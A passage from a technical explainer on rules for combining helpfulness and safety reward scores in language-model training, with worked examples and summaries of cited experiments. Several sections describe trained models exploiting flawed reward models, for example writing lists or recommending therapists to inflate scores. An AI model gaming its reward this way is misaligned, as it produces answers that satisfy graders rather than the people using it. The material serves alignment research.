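The first two columns of results are the controlled comparison. Between them, the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four grades, also fell by a third.

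These results support OpenAI's approach as a whole, but provide little evidence about multiplication in particular. The controlled experiment also changed the training examples used before reinforcement learning, which taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. It also introduced the credit for indirect help, which would discourage flat refusals under a weighted sum too. Safe help can also be rewarded without an explicit product. The OpenAI team notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful, without giving an explicit formula that combines the two.

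A product also depends on the safety grader's ability to judge degrees of harm, which is harder than telling safe from unsafe. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained found 94% of unsafe responses, but when sorting them into three levels of severity, it correctly identified only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. If a grader gives a fully helpful answer with a severe violation a safety score of 0.5 instead of 0, the answer earns 0.5, which is more than a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.4 would earn.

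## Taking the minimum or a soft minimum

Unlike a safety gate, a rule that takes the lowest score has no jump and never lowers the reward when a response becomes safer:

u = min(z₁, z₂, …, z_K).

Here z₁ to z_K are a response's margins over the reference on the K scores. Under the minimum, if safety is the lowest score, no gain in helpfulness can make up for even a small loss of safety. A soft minimum lets the other scores count a little.

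### Only the lowest score counts

Responses A to D from the earlier example have margins of (1, 1), (4, −2), (−1, 3) and (3, −1) on helpfulness and safety. A weighted sum with equal weights gives all four the same reward, while the minimum gives them 1, −2, −1 and −1. With the minimum, GRPO's advantages are 1.39 for A, −0.99 for B and −0.20 for C and D, so training favours A, the balanced response.

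The rule compares the helpfulness and safety margins directly, which assumes that falling one logit short of the reference is equally bad on either. C and D tie for this reason, although many developers would rather have an overcautious response (C) than an unsafe one (D). A developer who wants a stricter standard for safety can subtract a constant from the safety margin. With min(h, s − 1), C still gets −1 but D drops to −2.

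The minimum also depends only on the lowest score. A response with margins of (1, 9) earns no more than A. More worryingly, C's safety margin could fall from 3 to −1 without changing its reward. If the starting model is overcautious, helpfulness will be the lowest score on most responses, and the model can become much less safe before this lowers its reward.

### The soft minimum

The soft minimum keeps some credit for the other scores:

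u = −t · log[(exp(−z₁/t) + … + exp(−z_K/t))/K].

The temperature t is in the same units as the scores. When t is small, the lowest score contributes by far the largest term to the average. If the lowest score is m, the average lies between exp(−m/t)/K and exp(−m/t), so u lies between m and m + t log K. As t approaches 0, the upper bound approaches m, and so does u.

When t is large, exp(−z/t) is close to 1 − z/t. The average of the exponentials is then about 1 − (mean score)/t, so u approaches the mean score. The table also includes response E from the earlier example.

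| Response | Minimum | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (4, −2) | −2 | −1.31 | −0.30 | 0.56 | 1 |
| C (−1, 3) | −1 | −0.33 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1 |
| D (3, −1) | −1 | −0.33 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1 |
| E (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

To find the exchange rate, differentiate u with respect to one score. The slope for score i is

exp(−z_i/t)/(exp(−z₁/t) + … + exp(−z_K/t)).

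These slopes add up to 1, so for small changes the soft minimum behaves like a weighted sum that gives more weight to the lower scores. Dividing the slope for score i by the slope for score j gives the exchange rate, exp((z_j − z_i)/t), which depends only on the gap between the two scores.

For B, the gap is 6 logits. A tiny gain in safety makes up for a loss of helpfulness e⁶ ≈ 403 times as large at t = 1, and e² ≈ 7.4 times as large at t = 3. These ratios change as the scores change, so at t = 1, raising B's safety by a full logit makes up for a loss of only about 5.5 logits of helpfulness. No increase in helpfulness, however large, could offset a further fall in B's safety of more than 0.0025 logits at t = 1, or 0.38 logits at t = 3.

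The same formula helps choose t. Suppose a developer wants safety to count ten times as much as helpfulness when its score is 4 logits lower. Then exp(4/t) = 10, so t = 4/log(10), or about 1.7.

*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules to meet several requirements at once, writes the soft minimum with a sum instead of an average. This lowers every reward by t log K, which makes no difference when all responses have the same number of scores. It also considers the geometric mean, which is the Kth root of the product covered earlier, but the soft minimum, unlike the geometric mean, can handle negative scores.

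### The cost of noisy scores

Reward models make errors, and a minimum tends to select scores that are too low. For two scores a and b,

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

If two scores, a and b, have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, then a − b has a standard deviation of σ√2 and an average absolute size of 2σ/√π. The minimum is below the mean of the two scores by half their absolute difference, so on average it is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below the true value. With five such scores, the minimum averages about 1.16σ below the true value.

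This bias is largest when a response's scores are close together, so it does not fully cancel when training compares responses. Suppose a balanced response has true margins of (1, 1), a lopsided one has (0.6, 4), and each score has an error of 1 logit. The true minimums are 1 and 0.6, but the noisy minimums average 0.44 and 0.60. Noise can thus make the rule favour the lopsided response, which the rule is meant to prevent.

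A soft minimum has a smaller bias, about 0.21 logits at t = 1 and 0.08 at t = 3 for the balanced response.

The noisiest reward model also has too much influence. Suppose five scores have the same true value, but four have errors of 1 logit and one has errors of 3. The noisy score will be the lowest 37% of the time instead of 20%. A reward model that scores most responses lower than the others do will determine the reward even more often.

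Arbitrary offsets also distort a minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this when training reward models on comparisons by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two responses' scores, which pulls the sum towards zero. This gives copies of one reward model a common zero. It doesn't ensure that a score of zero represents an equally good standard of helpfulness and safety, so a developer combining these qualities still has to choose a reference score for each.

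### How training switches between scores

As the lowest score improves, another becomes the lowest, and training shifts to that one. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* helps predict how each score will change. For a small training step, a score's average rises if its covariance with the combined reward is positive across the model's own responses, and falls if the covariance is negative.

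If a model produces A, B, C and D equally often, the covariance with the minimum is 0.94 for safety and −0.94 for helpfulness, so training will at first raise safety and lower helpfulness. Once B and D are rare, the model mostly produces A and C. C's lower score is for helpfulness, so the signs of the covariances reverse, and training raises helpfulness and lowers safety somewhat. A developer who stops training too early could get an overcautious model and wrongly blame the rule for it.

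### Copies of one reward model

The reason for taking the minimum depends on what the scores measure. If they come from copies of one reward model, they all estimate the same quantity, so a low score from one suggests that the others may be too high. If each score represents a different group of people, all of them may be accurate, and taking the lowest is a decision about fairness. If each score measures a different quality, taking the lowest reflects a judgement that strength in one quality cannot make up for weakness in another.

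Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested taking the minimum score across five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses, then trained the five much smaller models on these labels. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against the five scores and checked its responses with the large reward model.

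In best-of-k selection with k up to 12,500, true quality never began to fall when responses were selected by their minimum score, but it did when they were selected by their mean score and the labels were noisy. All the ways of combining the five reward models improved final quality over a single small reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reduced the decline in quality but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty strength of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a strength of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance.

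Eisenstein and colleagues' results are less favourable to the minimum. They trained their reward models on human preferences and used more diverse copies. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size. The table compares a single reward model with five that were pretrained separately. It shows how often the response chosen by best-of-k beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model.

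| Task | Size of each reward model | One reward model | Minimum of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

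The minimum always beat a single reward model, but the mean beat the minimum in five of the six comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum "inferior to the alternatives" overall, though they report its scores only for best-of-k selection. The minimum did best with the smallest reward models on summaries, which fits their suggestion that high variance matters more in that setting.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum to the mean and reduces the computation needed by putting several small output layers on one shared network. But sharing a network is likely to make the output layers' errors more alike, and no combining rule can correct an error that they all make.

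Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated this problem by training on the mean of five reward models. In the human preference data for dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training, about half of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured quality, and lost their numbers when it measured factual accuracy. Taking the minimum would not have prevented this, because if all five reward models score a list higher than the same content in prose, the list's lowest score is also higher.

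### Groups of people

A reward model trained on everyone's judgements mostly reflects the majority. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train a reward model for each group and seek the policy that maximises

lowest group's average reward − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

They draw on the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which says that society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. Training repeats two steps:

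1. Calculate each group's average reward under the current model and find the lowest.
2. Update the model to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

When nobody knows who belongs to which group, the team starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it and repeats both steps. In the team's tests with two groups, the procedure sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

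In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes, and the team trained Tulu2-7B, an open chat model. GPT-4 also judged the results on 50 test instructions. Each cell below gives the win rates against the starting model for the first and second group. The ratios in the last two columns show how much the first group outnumbered the second in the training data.

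| Pair of groups | MaxMin | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

With 50 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between MaxMin and balanced data could be chance. MaxMin's advantage over the 10:1 data is more convincing because the minority gains 10 points or more in every pair. But the experiment can't show how much of that gain comes from taking the minimum, because MaxMin also had a separate reward model for each group, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare it with a plain average of those models.

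This method takes the minimum of averages, not of each response's scores, which matters to a developer who wants to use it for helpfulness and safety. The difference is large in the earlier example, where the starting model produces B, C and E equally often and γ = 1.

| Rule | B (4, −2) | C (−1, 3) | E (0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| Minimum of the averages | 28% | 42% | 29% |
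| Minimum for each response | 5% | 13% | 82% |

The best policy for the minimum of the averages is also best for a weighted sum, here with weights of about 0.46 on helpfulness and 0.54 on safety. The unsafe response B remains common, as it does with a limit on average harm.

The choice of rule also depends on whether it combines people or qualities. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the people affected and their constraints can change with every request, whereas a developer defines the qualities in advance. *Projection Optimization* (2025) handles the two in separate steps, first combining qualities by each group's own rule and then combining the groups.

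### Weighted shortfalls from a target

The plain minimum has no weights. Tchebycheff scalarization, an older method from multi-objective optimisation, adds them. The developer sets a target τ_i for each score, usually slightly better than the best achievable value, and a weight w_i. The reward depends on the largest weighted shortfall:

u = −max over i of w_i(τ_i − z_i).

With equal weights and equal targets, this ranks responses the same way as the minimum. The targets could instead be 4 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, the best margins in the example.

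| Response | Shortfalls | Reward, equal weights of 1 | Reward, weight of 2 on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | −3 | −4 |
| B | 0, 5 | −5 | −10 |
| C | 5, 0 | −5 | −5 |
| D | 1, 4 | −4 | −8 |
| E | 3.2, 2.2 | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Doubling the weight on safety puts the overcautious response C ahead of D. The weights also give the developer a simple way to describe the preferred balance. The weighted shortfalls are usually equal at the best solution, so a weight of 2 on safety allows a safety shortfall half as large as the helpfulness shortfall.

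Every efficient solution is optimal under some set of weights, including solutions like E that a weighted sum misses. However, the rule may also give the same value to an efficient solution and one that is worse on a score other than the lowest, just as the plain minimum gives both (1, 9) and (1, 1) a value of 1.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. Written for rewards instead of losses, it is

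u = −μ · log[exp(w₁(τ₁ − z₁)/μ) + … + exp(w_K(τ_K − z_K)/μ)].

This is a soft minimum of the weighted margins below target, with μ as the temperature and a sum instead of an average. It is within μ log K of the exact version. With positive weights, its best solution is always efficient, so it avoids the ties. μ may need to be small to recover every efficient solution.

The smooth version also converges faster. The exact rule has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, and gradient methods tend to bounce back and forth across it. When the losses are convex, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps under the exact rule, compared with 1/ε under the smooth version.

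Lin and colleagues trained networks for three tasks on indoor scenes and compared them with a separate network for each task. The smooth version improved average performance by 8.5%, equal weights improved it by 0.9%, and the exact version reduced it by 5.7%. In a separate test on engineering design problems, no single value of μ was best for all of them.

Those networks minimised losses averaged over many examples, and their gradients passed through the rule. The kink causes the same difficulty for a minimum of average rewards, as in MaxMin-RLHF. It matters less for a minimum of each response's scores, because GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward. In that case, the better reasons for smoothing are that it reduces the bias from noise and gives partial credit for the other scores.

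### Evidence for combining different qualities

The problems of noise bias, arbitrary offsets and shared errors apply to any minimum, whatever the scores measure. If the helpfulness and safety reward models share a bias towards long responses, the lower of their scores will have it too.

The gains that Coste and colleagues found with copies of one reward model do not carry over to models that score different qualities. When copies disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but a helpfulness model and a safety model can give very different scores and both be right, because a response can be very helpful and very unsafe. A developer who has five helpfulness models and one safety model should first combine the five helpfulness scores, for example by averaging them, and then take the minimum of that result and the safety score. Taking the minimum of all six at once would make helpfulness look worse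 than it is, because it would have five chances to be the lowest score.

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 seem to apply a minimum or soft minimum to different qualities in language model training. The most relevant is *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, which compared nine existing methods, including smooth Tchebycheff, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, smooth Tchebycheff improved all three, while the weighted sum improved some at the expense of others. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, both methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy. Smooth Tchebycheff may therefore help with some models, but it does not reliably prevent such trade-offs. None of the rewards measured safety.

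A plain minimum should prevent the failure that Yuan and colleagues saw in their mathematics experiment, because a wrong answer would earn 0 whatever its format and length. But a correct answer in the wrong format would also earn 0. Before training, only about a quarter of the model's responses to the test problems had the right format, so the model would have received little credit for correct answers.

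A soft minimum gives partial credit, but it can again score a wrong answer above a correct one. At t = 0.3, a wrong answer that meets the other two criteria gets 0.31, while a correct answer that fails both gets 0.12. The soft minimum treats all three rewards equally, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) finds that this can worsen performance on the main task when the other rewards are easier to earn. For this kind of task, accuracy would need a larger weight, as Tchebycheff scalarization allows.

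## Adding log-sigmoid scores and other rules with diminishing returns

A soft minimum leaves the developer to decide how much the higher scores should count. Wang and colleagues start instead from a goal, that each response should be good on every property, and work out which reward achieves it:

u = log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) + … + log σ(z_K).

Here z₁ to z_K are again the response's margins. Each term rises by almost one unit per logit when its margin is well below zero, but hardly rises when the margin is well above zero. The reward therefore has diminishing returns, so each further improvement in a score adds less to the reward than the one before.

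### From a goal to a reward

Wang and colleagues call a response good on a property if a judge would prefer it to the reference on that property. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this preference has probability σ(z).

Suppose someone sampled many responses from the starting model, asked a judge about each one, and kept only the good ones. Among those kept, the share of a response y would be proportional to π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y). The team takes this as its target and adds an exponent to control how strongly training favours good responses:

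π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/γ).

The exact solution to training with a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ). The two expressions match if exp(u) equals P(good | x, y), so the right reward is

u = log P(good | x, y) = log σ(z).

Training with γ = 1 is like keeping only the responses that one judge approves. Setting γ = 0.5 squares the probability of approval, as if two judges had to approve each response independently.

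With several properties, the response should be good on all of them, so the reward becomes log P(good on every property | x, y). Each reward model gives only the probability that the response is good on one property. If the judgements are independent, the joint probability is the product of these probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the log-sigmoids.

Wang and colleagues compare two responses to show how the log-sigmoid sum differs from a weighted sum. Judges prefer the first response to the reference 90% of the time on both properties. They prefer the second 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The raw margins are (2.20, 2.20) and (−0.20, 4.60). Both pairs add up to about 4.4, so a plain sum gives the two responses the same score. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.4455 for the second. With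 γ = 1, training on the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the odds of the first over the second by the ratio of these chances, about 1.8. With γ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 400.

The rule also separates the five responses used in earlier examples.

| Response | Good on helpfulness | Good on safety | Good on both | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 73% | 73% | 53% | −0.63 |
| B (4, −2) | 98% | 12% | 12% | −2.15 |
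| C (−1, 3) | 27% | 95% | 26% | −1.36 |
| D (3, −1) | 95% | 27% | 26% | −1.36 |
| E (0.8, 0.8) | 69% | 69% | 48% | −0.74 |

If the starting model produces only B, C and E, equally often, then with γ = 1 the ideal policy produces B 14% of the time, C 30% and E 56%. Weakening the KL penalty to γ = 0.1 raises E's share to more than 99%. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the same change reduces E's share from 29% to 6%.

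### When the judgements are not independent

Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, a judge's verdict on one property is independent of the verdict on another. Under this assumption, helpful responses can still be more or less likely to be safe than unhelpful ones. The assumption can fail if judges notice different things.

Suppose half of all judges spot a wrong dose in a response about medicines. Those judges prefer the reference on both helpfulness and safety, while the others prefer the response on both. Another response explains how to pick a lock. Half of the judges realise that the method works and consider the response helpful but unsafe, while the others consider it useless but harmless. Both responses have a 50% chance of being good on each property, so the rule gives both a reward of log 0.25, or −1.39. But half of the judges would call the first response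 good on both properties, and none would say that of the second.

If the two probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the true joint probability can be anywhere from max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) to min(p₁, p₂). It reaches the upper end when the judges' verdicts agree as much as possible, and ranking responses by that upper end is the same as ranking them by their lowest margin. The range is wide for mediocre responses but narrow for good ones. In Wang and colleagues' example, the joint probability is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one. The balanced response's joint probability is therefore at least 1.78 times as high, however the judgements are related.

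Near-duplicate scores are a more common problem. They count double here, as in a weighted sum, unless the developer averages them first. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats all the criteria on a checklist as evidence about one underlying quality, which it estimates with a model borrowed from educational testing. This approach suits overlapping measures of general quality better than it suits helpfulness and safety, which can conflict.

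Sometimes one property matters only if another holds. Citing evidence well, for example, deserves little credit if the facts are wrong. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw a graph of such dependencies for each prompt and discount a criterion's score when its prerequisite probably fails. If a response has a 0.9 probability of using evidence well but only a 0.2 probability of being factual, their default setting for a strong prerequisite reduces the first number to

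0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32.

They then take a weighted sum, so they do not test the log-sigmoid rule. A developer could still apply a similar correction before taking logarithms. The table gives the average score of the trained models on three benchmarks for medicine, writing and law.

| Model | Plain weighted sum | Hard gate on prerequisites | Discount for failed prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
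| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

A developer can avoid the assumption by asking the judge whether a response is good on every property. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a version for checklists, in which several criteria are combined into one item that counts only if all of them hold. This accounts for any dependence between the criteria, but the developer no longer gets a separate score for each one.

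### How much one score can make up for another

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z). One more unit of score 1 therefore offsets a loss of

σ(−z₁)/σ(−z₂)

units of score 2. Unlike the soft minimum's exchange rate, this depends on where the margins stand relative to the references as well as on the gap between them.

| Helpfulness margin | Safety margin | Helpfulness offset by one unit of safety |
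|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 49 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 3 | 19 |
| −4 | −8 | 1.02 |

Response B has a helpfulness margin of 4 and a safety margin of −2, so a tiny gain in safety makes up for a loss of helpfulness 49 times as large. This rate falls quickly as safety rises and helpfulness drops, so raising B's safety by a full logit offsets a drop in helpfulness of only about 4.3 logits. If B's safety fell by more than about 0.02 logits, no increase in helpfulness could make up for it.

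The last row of the table shows a weakness of the rule. When both margins are far below zero, both slopes are close to 1, so the rule is nearly a plain sum. A response with margins of (−4, −8) is much less safe than one with (−6, −6), but their rewards are almost the same, at −12.02 and −12.00. If a prompt leads the starting model to produce only very unsafe and unhelpful responses, the rule gives almost no extra weight to the worse of the two scores.

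Expanding the formula explains this. Since σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the reward for helpfulness h and safety s is

u = −log[(1 + exp(−h))(1 + exp(−s))]
= −log[1 + exp(−h) + exp(−s) + exp(−(h + s))].

The two middle terms alone would give a soft minimum with a temperature of 1, in the version that uses a sum instead of an average. The 1 keeps the reward from rising above zero, so raising either score further adds almost nothing once both are high. When both margins are negative, the last term, which comes from multiplying the brackets, is the largest and makes the reward close to h + s. With more than two scores, every combination of them has a similar term.

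The whole expression is a soft minimum of 0, h, s and h + s. The lowest of these always equals min(h, 0) + min(s, 0), which is the response's total shortfall against its references, expressed as a negative number. So the rule roughly adds up the shortfalls, whereas the minimum margin, when negative, reflects only the largest one. Responses with margins of (4, −2) and (−2, −2) tie under the minimum, but the log-sigmoid sum gives them −2.15 and −4.25.

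The two rules can also rank responses differently. The minimum ranks (1, 1) above (0.6, 4), but the log-sigmoid sum ranks (0.6, 4) higher, because a 65% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 98% chance on safety give a 63% chance of being good on both, compared with 53% for (1, 1).

The log-sigmoid rule sets the trade-off between scores separately for each response, whereas the adaptive weights that Yuan and colleagues tested are the same for every response in a batch.

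### Setting the balance with the reference

A developer can shift the balance between two scores by changing their reference values, without weights. Lowering the reference for safety raises every safety margin, so more responses reach the flat part of the curve and training concentrates on helpfulness. Raising it has the opposite effect.

Changing a reference acts like changing a weight for good responses but barely affects the trade-off between scores for very poor ones. Suppose a developer raises the helpfulness reference by one logit. For response A, which had margins of (1, 1), one unit of helpfulness now offsets 1.86 units of safety instead of 1. For a response that had margins of (5, 5), the rate rises from 1 to 2.7, but for one that had (−5, −5), it stays at about 1.

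Wang and colleagues leave the terms unweighted because they see no clear interpretation for weights, but a whole-number weight has one. Doubling the safety term gives log(σ(s)²), the log-probability that two separately chosen judges would both prefer the response on safety. Unlike a change of reference, the doubled term still doubles the value of safety when both margins are far below zero. A weight may therefore be better for a developer who cares most about the least safe responses.

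Wang and colleagues chose their references based on which fixed weights worked best in a weighted sum. The best weight on helpfulness was 0.5 in best-of-k selection, so they set both references to the median score of the starting model's responses. The best weight was 0.6 in reinforcement learning, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the estimated 75% quantile.

Both settings were lower than the 85% quantile they recommend when training on one reward. They reasoned that pursuing two goals at once is harder, so the model is less likely to reach the flat part of the curve too soon. They say their choices were probably not the best possible.

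If the reference score is too low, the reward stops rising while responses are still poor, and if it is too high, every response falls on the nearly straight part of the curve, where the rule again works like a plain sum. Wang and colleagues advise choosing a score that represents a good response, that the model being trained can realistically reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions.

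### Wang and colleagues' experiments

The team used Anthropic's public comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of the data to train two reward models based on T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They used the other half to train the assistant, PaLM-2-XXS, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the assistant on the preferred responses from the helpfulness data.

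They compared the log-sigmoid sum with a weighted sum of the raw scores. For best-of-k selection, they sampled up to 191 responses per prompt. For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO for 20,000 steps at a range of KL penalties, using only prompts from the helpfulness data. They used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, to check whether each response scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

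The log-sigmoid sum did better than the weighted sum in both settings. In reinforcement learning, it was ahead even when the model's KL divergence from its starting point was small. As the divergence grew, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened. The log-sigmoid sum also produced more responses with similar scores on the two qualities, while the weighted sum often produced responses that scored high on one and low on the other.

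The baseline was reasonably strong. Wang and colleagues say they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9, although they list only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in their PPO settings. Since 0.6 did best, a weight outside that range would probably not have closed the gap.

Part of the gain came from less exploitation of flaws in the reward models. When the team trained on one raw reward at a time, the models learned to raise their helpfulness scores by writing lists and their harmlessness scores by recommending doctors or therapists. The log-sigmoid transformation made both behaviors much less common. Training on the sum of the raw scores made exploitation worse than training on either score alone. The model pushed its harmlessness score very high, then made up for the lost helpfulness by exploiting the helpfulness reward model.

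The transformation discourages this by shrinking differences between scores that are already high. In the earlier example, where two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds in favour of the second by only 1.01, instead of by ten.

The best-of-k results are the clearest evidence about the combining rule itself. With a single reward, a centred log-sigmoid doesn't change the ranking of responses to a prompt, so best-of-k would pick the same response with or without it. Any improvement with two rewards must therefore come from how the rule combines them. With reinforcement learning, the diminishing returns on each score could also explain the gain. The earlier tests of centring and the log-sigmoid by themselves don't settle this because they used only the helpfulness reward.

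However, the measure of success favoured the log-sigmoid sum. A response won if it beat the median on both qualities, and in the best-of-k test, the rule selected the response most likely to do so. The experiment confirms that the rule does what it was derived to achieve, but it does not show that people would prefer the resulting assistant overall. The T5-XXL judge was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may share some of their errors.

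These models were also very small by current standards. A rule that discounts extreme scores helps most when those scores are unreliable, so its advantage may shrink with better reward models. But the argument for rewarding responses that are good on both qualities does not depend on model size. No later study seems to have repeated the two-reward comparison on a larger model.

A developer who tries the rule will probably need a weaker KL penalty. Once a score is high, raising it further adds little to the log-sigmoid reward, so Wang and colleagues used smaller penalties to reach the same KL divergence as with raw scores. Their weakest penalty for the log-sigmoid sum was 0.014, about a fifth of the weakest they used for the best weighted sum.

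### Later tests of bent and bounded scores

Later studies have tested the parts of the rule separately. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the log-sigmoid to a single reward and compared it with several alternatives. The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used a language model to judge the results. The win rates below are against the starting model and are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench is a test of conversation.

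| Training reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid of the margin | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the margin | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training with the log-sigmoid avoided the collapse that the raw score caused, but the model still scored slightly lower on the first measure than it had before training. Fu and colleagues report that the model's reward kept rising while its win rate fell. They argue that rewards should be bounded, because very large rewards make it hard for PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, to learn. The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below.

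The comparison may have put the log-sigmoid at a disadvantage. Fu and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.005, about a quarter of the weakest penalty Wang and colleagues used for the transformed helpfulness reward. They also set the reference at the 85% quantile, so most early responses would have been on the nearly straight part of the curve. The result still suggests that the transformation cannot replace a sufficiently strong KL penalty.

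Fu and colleagues' preferred reward, the plain sigmoid, works well for one score but would be risky for combining helpfulness and safety. Because σ(z) is almost flat for very negative margins, it penalises extreme harm little more than moderate harm. A response with a helpfulness margin of 4 and a safety margin of −10 would get σ(4) + σ(−10) = 0.98, nearly as much as one that matches both references, which gets 1. The log-sigmoid sum gives them −10.02 and −1.39. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, which can destabilise training but also lets it penalise severe harm heavily.

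In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested sums of many scores by training Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that each had 31 or 32 criteria. Each score was a judge model's log-odds of answering "yes" when asked whether the response met a criterion. They compared adding the raw scores, adding their sigmoids, and clipping the scores to a range before adding. For each group of responses, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster and used the clusters' medians as the limits of the range.

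| Training reward | Score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.3 |
| Sum of raw scores | 45.8 |
| Sum of sigmoids | 48.5 |
| Sum of clipped scores | 52.2 |

The results are averages over three runs, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. The results support limiting the influence of extreme scores and fitting the limits to each prompt. The sigmoid's midpoint was fixed at zero, and in one group where most scores were negative, it mapped 18 of 24 scores to less than 0.3, which left little difference between them. A log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero would have the opposite problem in such a group, since most scores would fall on its straight part.

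The experiment did not include the log-sigmoid sum or a measure of safety. Clipping would be a poor choice for a safety score because it treats all responses below the lower limit as equally bad.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo some of the rule's diminishing returns. Two excellent responses with margins of (5, 5) and (7, 7) have log-sigmoid sums that differ by only 0.01, but as a group of two they get the same advantages as a pair with margins of (−2, −2) and (2, 2). If both pairs were in the same batch, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as suggested earlier, would keep the first pair's advantages much smaller than the second's. Wang and colleagues used PPO, so their results don't show how much this matters.

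### The Inada transformation

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal et al., 2025) takes the idea of diminishing returns from economics. The Inada conditions describe how satisfaction should depend on the amount of a good, such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less than the one before. The value of an extra piece approaches zero as the amount of bread grows without limit, and approaches infinity as the amount falls to zero.

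The team adapts a standard function that meets these conditions. For a score r and a threshold τ, the transformed score is

- ((r − τ + 1)^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a) if r is above τ, or log(r − τ + 1) when a = 1;
- b(r − τ) if r is at or below τ.

The curvature a controls how quickly returns diminish above the threshold. The penalty factor b sets how much the transformed reward falls for each unit the score drops below the threshold. Because this slope is constant, the transformation does not meet the last Inada condition, which requires the slope to become infinite.

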